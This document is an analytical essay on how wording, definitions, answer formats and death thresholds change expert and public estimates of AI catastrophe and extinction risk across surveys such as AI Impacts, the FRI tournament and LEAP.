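In another question, each respondent had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, and 37.8% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Across the three questions specifically about extinction, the share giving at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues summarize the four shares as between 38% and 51%, "depending on how we asked".

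The question with five outcomes resembles the Delphi study's severity question, and its lower mean fits support theory, which predicts that people give a disaster a lower probability when the alternatives are listed. The wording should have raised the mean, since "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment and the question was conditional on the arrival of very powerful AI. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, because the extinction questions came at the end of the survey.

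The same answers limit how strongly these researchers could have been pulled towards equal shares. In the earlier formula, a person with a pull of λ gives each of five outcomes at least 20% × λ. At least half of the respondents gave the worst outcome 5% or less, so their λ was at most 0.25. The Delphi experts used a different scale with different instructions, so their pull might have been stronger. But if a typical Delphi expert's λ was also at most 0.25, the pull would account for at most 5 percentage points of any estimate.

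The choice of question also affects whether researchers appear to have become less worried over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general question about extinction hardly changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

The effect of a wording change is much harder to identify without random assignment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked an audience at Harvard University an adapted version of the general question about extinction. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. But the organizers had added a condition to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank box. More than two years had also passed between the two surveys, and people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Any of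 these differences could have raised the answers.

### The dispute over the extinction questions

News reports presented the median as a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections from several AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He argued that they were written from the perspective of people who already see AI as an existential threat, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. He objected that the survey's questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen, what the AI systems could do, or over what time frame.

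Grace told the magazine that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. In a later *FAQ* replying to critics, AI Impacts pointed out that the medians were 5% or 10% in every version. It also said that researchers who had thought little about the effects of very advanced AI had the same 5% median as the whole group, so people with a special interest in the subject can't have produced that figure alone.

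In the experiments, the question that assumed very powerful AI had the lowest mean answer of the four, so that assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results. Van Erven is right that the general question doesn't specify a mechanism. But the version that specified one, a failure to control AI, got higher answers, so a more specific question would not necessarily have led to less alarming headlines.

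The reply is weaker against Dietterich's broader point. All four questions mention human extinction, so comparing them can't show whether mentioning it raises the estimates. If it raised all four equally, the medians would still agree. The data may already allow a useful comparison, because half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. If the other half gave higher probabilities to "extremely bad" outcomes, that would suggest that context matters. AI Impacts mentions this design in its defence but doesn't report the comparison.

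AI Impacts also uses the different versions to draw a conclusion about the whole group. It argues that a typical researcher who sees at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within 100 years must also see at least a 5% chance over all time. This is valid for anyone whose answers are consistent. But by the same reasoning, the 10% median for a loss of control would imply a general risk of at least 10%, and the people who got the general question gave a median of only 5%. A median of about 5% is therefore a fair summary of the researchers' answers, but those answers were not consistent enough to support precise deductions.

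The survey's designers added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to human extinction in the definition of the outcome because they also wanted to include disasters that would effectively end humanity without killing everyone. AI Impacts acknowledges that this makes it unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some respondents' written comments were about other outcomes. A headline about wiping out humanity describes a narrower event than the one the researchers rated. Standardizing the question can't prevent this, because people who read only the headline don't see the question.

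### Five per cent or one in 15 million

A study of the public found a much larger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, held a long forecasting tournament on threats to humanity and surveyed 912 college graduates. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). When the graduates answered in percentages, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

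In a follow-up survey, the researchers gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). People then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

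The first figure is 750,000 times lower than 5%. If it is right, human extinction this century is less likely than a given baby growing up to be president. The clinicians' estimates only halved on a scale with more small numbers, but that scale stopped at "less than 1 in 1,000", so the estimates had much less room to fall.

These respondents were not experts, so the study can't show how much the format would affect people who work on AI. The tournament's own specialists, who answered in percentages, gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI. The superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median of 0.38%. There is no comparable "1 in X" result for either group. Many of the specialists had thought about the question before and may already have had a number in mind, so the format should sway them less. But even an effect a thousand times weaker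 than the public's would change an estimate by a factor of 750.

The study also introduced a new answer format and a list of mostly rare events at the same time, and either could have lowered people's answers. People usually see odds like one in a million in reports of lotteries and freak accidents, so the "1 in X" format alone may make them think of tiny numbers, while percentages make them think of numbers between 1 and 99. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving some people the examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others the "1 in X" format with everyday events.

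AI Impacts doubts that the effect undermines its own survey. A researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would have 0% and 1% as the obvious choices, not 5%. Many researchers answered 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant something minuscule. This is a good argument against the idea that people knew what they thought and rounded it badly, but it is less convincing if they had no definite number in mind until they saw the question. Someone who feels that extinction is "unlikely but possible" might write 5% on one form and 1 in a million on another.

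Neither answer is clearly more accurate. AI Impacts notes that lower numbers aren't necessarily more reliable, and a list that includes events as unlikely as being struck by lightning or a newborn becoming president could push estimates too low. Grace and colleagues still take the result as a warning that answers to a single question may be a poor guide to the facts.

The Delphi study used percentage points throughout, which makes any chance below 1% look negligible. Its estimates for catastrophe are mostly far above 1%, so the rounding argument applies to them too. They cover events less extreme than extinction, since a loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe. Nobody has tested whether the same experts would have given similar answers in a "1 in X" format.

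### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), included a question about three scenarios for AI in 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress.

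Each scenario had a detailed description. In the slow one, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and can write a three-minute song as good as a major record label's. But it rarely solves difficult scientific problems in new ways, and household robots are slow and need some help. Experts were instructed to consider what AI could do, not how widely people used it, and to count an ability only if it was reliable and cost no more than a human professional.

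Critics objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and that the question offered no slower option. One of the report's authors replied that experts only had to pick the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered even slower outcomes. That is logically correct, but the work on partition dependence suggests that a fourth option, such as "little progress since 2025", would have raised the total for the slower outcomes.

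The author also mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, while others thought the same text described something close to human-level AI. The definition was long and gave concrete examples, but readers still understood it differently. They had to decide whether AI could do only the listed tasks or anything of similar difficulty, and how good a "respectable" short story has to be.

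The more serious mistake was that the report presented predicted vote shares as probabilities. The experts estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, but the report gave their answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. The two measures can differ widely, since a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win the election.

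Let *q* be the probability an expert gives to rapid progress. Let *a* be the share of panelists the expert thinks would vote for "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share who would do so if it didn't. The vote share the expert should expect is

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

If the panelists always voted correctly, *a* would be 1 and *b* would be 0, and the vote share would equal the probability. Since people already disagree about whether the slow scenario has happened, that seems optimistic. The reported 23% fits quite different beliefs:

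| Vote "rapid" if it happens (*a*) | Vote "rapid" if it doesn't (*b*) | Probability of rapid progress (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The values of *a* and *b* are invented, but the question gave no information about what the experts assumed.

The institute asked about the panel's votes because nobody will be able to measure objectively in 2030 which scenario came true. Researchers can count votes, so they can score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. The difficulty is that experts have to forecast both the progress of AI and their colleagues' opinions.

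titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argues that many experts probably misread the question, because it was long and complicated and didn't remind them what they were estimating. After the criticism, the institute changed the report's wording by early December 2025. It now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change in its announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, but maintained that the problem doesn't affect the report's main findings.

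The new wording matches the question but may not match the answers. If titotal is right, some experts gave a probability and others a share of votes, and the average mixes the two. In that case, neither the old nor the new description is quite accurate, and no rewording can fix that. titotal suggests instead asking experts directly for the probability of each level of progress, and using separate questions for the forecasts the institute wants to score.

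During the dispute, the report's author said that the panel includes tests of framing and of how it collects answers, and that the institute would share more about them later. Such tests would be valuable because the large "1 in X" effect was found among members of the public, and LEAP could ask experts, superforecasters and the public the same randomly varied questions.

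## Comparisons between surveys that define risks differently

Few surveys assign question wordings at random, so studying how a definition affects answers usually requires comparing separate surveys. These surveys also differ in their respondents, dates and formats. Comparing them can still rule out some explanations for differences in their results, especially if the same people answered more than one version of a question.

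### A million deaths or 800 million

In the Delphi study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like privacy and democracy. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, it meant the death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median probability of such a catastrophe from AI by 2030 was 0.01% among 88 superforecasters and 0.35% among 30 AI experts. The Delphi study's highest estimate, 21.5%, is about 60 times the median for the tournament's AI experts.

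In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues call the comparison difficult and attribute the tournament's lower numbers to its stricter definition. The definition could well explain part of the gap, since any event that kills 800 million people also kills a million. But the two projects differed in many other ways.

| | Delphi study | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths required | More than 1 million | About 800 million |
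| Other ways to qualify | Financial loss and eight other kinds of harm | None |
| Subject | One AI risk at a time | AI as a whole |
| Respondents | AI risk specialists | Superforecasters and AI experts |
| Date of forecasts | September to November 2025 | June to October 2022 |
| Period covered | Five years | About eight years |
| Response format | 100 points divided among five levels | A probability for each date |
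| Published figure | Mean | Median |

Two of these differences should have made the tournament's numbers higher. Its forecasts covered a longer period, and a catastrophe from AI as a whole is at least as likely as one from a single AI risk. The other differences must therefore account for more than a sixtyfold gap.

The choice of average could explain much of the difference between surveys. When AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction from AI, the mean was 16.2% and the median 5%, so reporting the mean instead of the median more than triples the headline figure. The response format also matters because the tournament's estimates are so low. A Delphi expert who thought a catastrophe was impossible, but whose pull towards equal shares (λ) was only 0.02, would give it 0.4%, which is more than the tournament experts' whole estimate.

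The tournament's forecasters made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters most of all, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The tournament's figures are best read as a record of opinion in 2022. Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress didn't necessarily underestimate its dangers, but they might give different answers today.

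The figure also depends on whose forecasts are included. Participants in the tournament were asked to predict each other's forecasts. Among the five AI experts who did this best, the median forecast for a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.03%, less than a tenth of the figure for all the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025, so past accuracy doesn't show which group to trust.

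### The same people at several thresholds

Some surveys have asked the same people about several death tolls, which removes the differences in respondents and dates. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report the answers of participants at a conference in Oxford, who gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100. These are some of the medians:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
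|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Raising the threshold from a million deaths to a billion cut the estimate for a natural pandemic by a factor of 12 but only halved the estimate for AI. The participants may have thought a superintelligent system would either stay under control or kill nearly everyone. The Delphi study also covered ordinary chatbots and today's hacking tools, for which a death toll in the low millions seems much more likely than one in the billions.

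There is no standard rate for converting an estimate from one threshold to another. If the stricter threshold halves the estimate, other differences between the Delphi study and the tournament must account for a thirtyfold gap. If it divides the estimate by 12, they must account for a fivefold gap. The Oxford survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating its results with caution. They excluded blank answers, some of which may have been meant as zero.

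The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides a more recent comparison, using forecasts from LEAP, the institute's regular expert panel. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the median forecasts for 2050 were 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If an overall estimate would fall between these two figures, the lower threshold raised the probability at least twelvefold.

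This comparison is stronger evidence that thresholds matter than the gap between the Delphi study and the tournament is, because one panel answered both questions in the same survey. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the death threshold, since only the question with the lower threshold also counted financial damage.

The panel's answers are also hard to reconcile with the Delphi results. The LEAP experts gave a median 25% chance that an event of the smaller kind, if it happens at all, will come by 2031. Multiplying this by 62%, their median probability that such an event happens, gives roughly a 16% chance of one by 2031. The Delphi panel on dangerous capabilities gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by September 2030, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. The answers could still be consistent if the Delphi experts were mostly thinking of damage to democracy or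 of many small losses that add up to $100 billion, since neither counts as a single event with 50 deaths. Otherwise, the Delphi panel was more worried, or a few very high answers raised its mean.

LEAP and the tournament, by contrast, defined a global catastrophe in almost the same way. Their experts' medians are fairly close, even though the surveys took place almost four years apart:

| Catastrophe from AI by | Tournament, 2022 | LEAP 2026, slow progress | LEAP 2026, rapid progress |
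|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2% | 10% |

(The institute describes the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is about twelvefold.)

Surveying mostly different people in 2026 made less difference than one might expect, which suggests that the date alone doesn't explain why the Delphi estimates are so much higher. The definition of catastrophe, the response format and the choice of specialists remain plausible explanations, but these surveys don't provide enough information to separate their effects.

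### Sceptics and concerned forecasters

People who disagree about one definition of disaster may nearly agree about another. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 who were very concerned spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking in pairs.

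The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered human extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about less extreme outcomes:

| Outcome | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
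| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Any of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The outcomes in the last row were extinction, a 50% fall in population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

Rosenberg and colleagues write that the groups were closer on the second question than on the first. The ratio between the groups' answers fell from about 167 to 32, but the difference grew from about 20 to 31 percentage points. Whether a new definition reduces disagreement can therefore depend on which measure a researcher uses.

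On the last question the groups nearly agreed by either measure. It had a much longer horizon and a wider set of outcomes, but the horizon probably mattered more, because the groups stayed far apart on the question about 60% of people dying, which widened the outcome but kept the 2100 deadline. The concerned group concentrated its probability for the wider set of outcomes before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A deadline of 2100 would therefore exclude most of the risk the sceptics saw. Asking about each outcome separately may also have raised both groups' totals.

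Differences in wording may not explain all of the original dispute. The participants could summarize each other's arguments well, and they still disagreed about what would happen this century. The Forecasting Research Institute regards the two groups' different long-term expectations as a real source of disagreement. However, the organizers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't represent AI experts and superforecasters in general.

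The definition of existential catastrophe left out an outcome that many people would consider existential. If AI systems took permanent control but kept a few million people alive in a growing economy, humanity would not have gone extinct or collapsed. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the project partly because they had come to see this kind of takeover as more likely than a catastrophe that met the definition. Someone who saw only the lower number might think this participant had become more optimistic.

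Even when surveys use the same broad definition of a risk, estimates can differ with the cause named in the question. In May 2021, 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk estimated how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The median was 20% when the question gave the cause as too little technical research on AI safety, and 30% when it gave the cause as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

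Everyone received both questions, so a difference in respondents can't explain the gap. It isn't a framing effect either, because the questions are about different causes. One respondent answered 20% to the first and 90% to the second, explaining that technical research was necessary but that much else had to go right. Others gave the first a higher probability.

Respondents also had trouble interpreting the outcome, which was the same in both questions. One noted that a future could be far better than the present and still drastically worse than the best possible one. This respondent tried to compromise between that reading and the destruction of the world, and would have given a lower answer if only destruction had counted. The survey's 30% and the tournament experts' 3% for extinction refer to very different ideas of disaster, and they come from groups that were probably not equally worried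 to begin with.

### Definitions of human-level AI

Surveys about when AI will match people have the same problem. Their definitions differ in the share of tasks AI has to perform, whose performance it has to beat, how much it may cost and whether physical work counts.

AI Impacts asks survey respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about a much lower standard, machines that can do at least 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060, almost the same date as in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which used the harder standard.

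One explanation is that researchers became more pessimistic between 2016 and 2019, and the easier definition cancelled this out. Another is that they had a general idea of "human-level AI" in both years and paid little attention to the details. The 2019 survey also displayed a definition where the 2016 one gave only a reminder. People are more likely to use a definition that is in front of them, so even identical wording might have produced different answers. The surveys differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which explanation is right.

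*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that meets a detailed set of criteria. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (one who is better than 90% of their colleagues) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But a footnote in the same post describes the question as the year when AI beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could easily meet the full definition without meeting the one in the footnote.

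The median date among the LEAP experts was 2050, later than the 2047 in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, even though the LEAP definition excludes physical work and allows much higher costs. The dates aren't directly comparable, because the LEAP experts gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, then gave a date assuming this happens. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. A similar calculation from their later dates gives an overall 50% chance by around 2057. They were also predicting the panel's opinion, which could lag behind the technology.

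Definitions of advanced AI also affect risk estimates. Hadshar reports that, after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that a certain kind of AI arrives by 2070. The experts' median was 6% for AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or change the world as profoundly, and 3% for "transformative AI", defined by a year in which the world economy grows to more than 115% of its previous peak. The superforecasters gave 1% in both cases.

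The gap between the experts' answers may reflect a real difference between the two conditions. An economy that grows by 15% in a year is presumably still working, so the second condition describes a world in which some things have gone well. But the gap could also be due to chance, because there were only 23 experts and they favored round numbers.

### Two precedents outside AI

In 1987, the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its managers and specialists compared 31 environmental problems. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other threats to health, damage to ecosystems, and effects on welfare such as damage to property, and did not try to combine the four rankings. The Delphi study's severity scale instead combines ten kinds of harm by counting whichever is worst. The EPA's method lets readers see which kind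 of harm put a problem near the top, but it doesn't give a single list of priorities.

The 31 problems mostly followed the laws and programmes that the agency administered. Active and abandoned hazardous waste sites were separate problems, for example, because different laws covered them. This made the results easier to apply within the agency, but it also affected the order. Suppose that waste sites cause 100 cancers a year and pesticides cause 40. If the sites count as one problem, they come first. If the law divides them into three kinds that cause 35, 35 and 30 cancers, pesticides come first, although nobody's health has changed. (These figures are invented.)

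In *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (2000), Granger Morgan and colleagues argue that any practical ranking has to group hazards into a manageable number of categories, and that the choice of categories involves value judgements that can change the result. They suggest starting with categories based on the sources of harm or the events that set it off, then adjusting them for other purposes. Ranking the same hazards several times under different categories would be informative, but they doubt agencies would have the money or patience for it.

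Dividing a category could have a similar effect in the Delphi study. A catastrophe from any of several causes is at least as likely as one from the most likely cause alone, so breadth alone can raise the rating of a category such as dangerous capabilities. Splitting it into deception, weapons development and self-copying software could place all three lower on the list than the original category, even if the experts' beliefs stayed the same.

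The World Economic Forum's report on global risks now bases its rankings on a yearly survey, but the list of risks and their definitions change between editions. The 2023 edition included AI in a category for the harmful effects of "frontier technologies", along with biotechnology and quantum computing, while the 2024 edition gave AI its own category. AI's position in 2024 therefore has no counterpart in 2023, and readers cannot tell from the rankings alone how much concern about AI had grown in between.

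The Forum used to ask respondents to rate how likely each risk was and how much damage it would do, but since the 2022 edition its main ranking has been by severity. A risk that is very likely but only moderately harmful could therefore fall in the ranking even if no one's view of it changed.

### Keeping a definition or revising it

A survey's categories may gradually become outdated if they are never revised, and the Forum had good reason to give AI its own category as the technology became more important. But such a revision means that later results cannot be compared directly with earlier ones.

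In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are an example of level 7, electricity of level 8 and agriculture of level 9. Among the people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the people and the question were the same, the rise cannot be due to new respondents or a new definition. Some forecasts changed by more than one level, with 15% of participants raising theirs that much and 11% lowering theirs.

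LEAP also shows how quickly a definition can become outdated. In the wave about major risks, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that wave closed, the American government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the order didn't count as such a restriction because the models had already been released. A broader question about any government restriction would now be more useful in some ways, but its answers couldn't be compared with the earlier 50%.

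A definition can change in meaning even when its wording stays the same. A threshold of $100 billion becomes easier to reach as prices rise. At 3% annual inflation, $100 billion in ten years would buy what about $74 billion buys now. Rosenberg and colleagues avoided this problem by stating their threshold for economic collapse in 2022 dollars. Definitions that compare AI with people have a similar weakness, because workers who use AI get better at their jobs. The LEAP definition of AGI avoids this by fixing the human standard at 2025 performance.

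Bridging lets researchers revise a definition and still compare results across survey rounds. For one round, they run a split-ballot experiment in which one group gets the old wording and another gets the new. The difference between the two groups' answers estimates the effect of the revision, separately from any change in opinion since the last round.

Suppose that in a 2028 bridging round, experts put the probability of catastrophe at 13% under the old definition of false information and 17% under a revised one. If experts put it at 21% under the revised definition in 2031, researchers can subtract the 4-point difference and estimate 17% under the old one. Researchers could instead assume that the revision multiplies estimates by 17/13, which gives about 16% under the old definition. A single bridging round can't show which assumption is better. Both assumptions fail if the effect of the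 revision changes over time. If the revised definition adds false information spread by AI agents, for example, the gap will grow as people use agents more.

The bigger obstacle for a study like the Delphi is the size of its panels. Splitting its 71 experts on false information between two wordings would leave about 35 for each. If their answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 9 points either way, so the researchers couldn't reliably detect a 4-point effect. If all 71 experts answered both versions, and the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8, the interval would shrink to about 3 points either way. But experts who see both versions may try to be consistent, or may exaggerate a difference they think the researchers expect. Randomizing the order would let the researchers compare only the first answers, but they would again have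 only about 35 experts for each wording.
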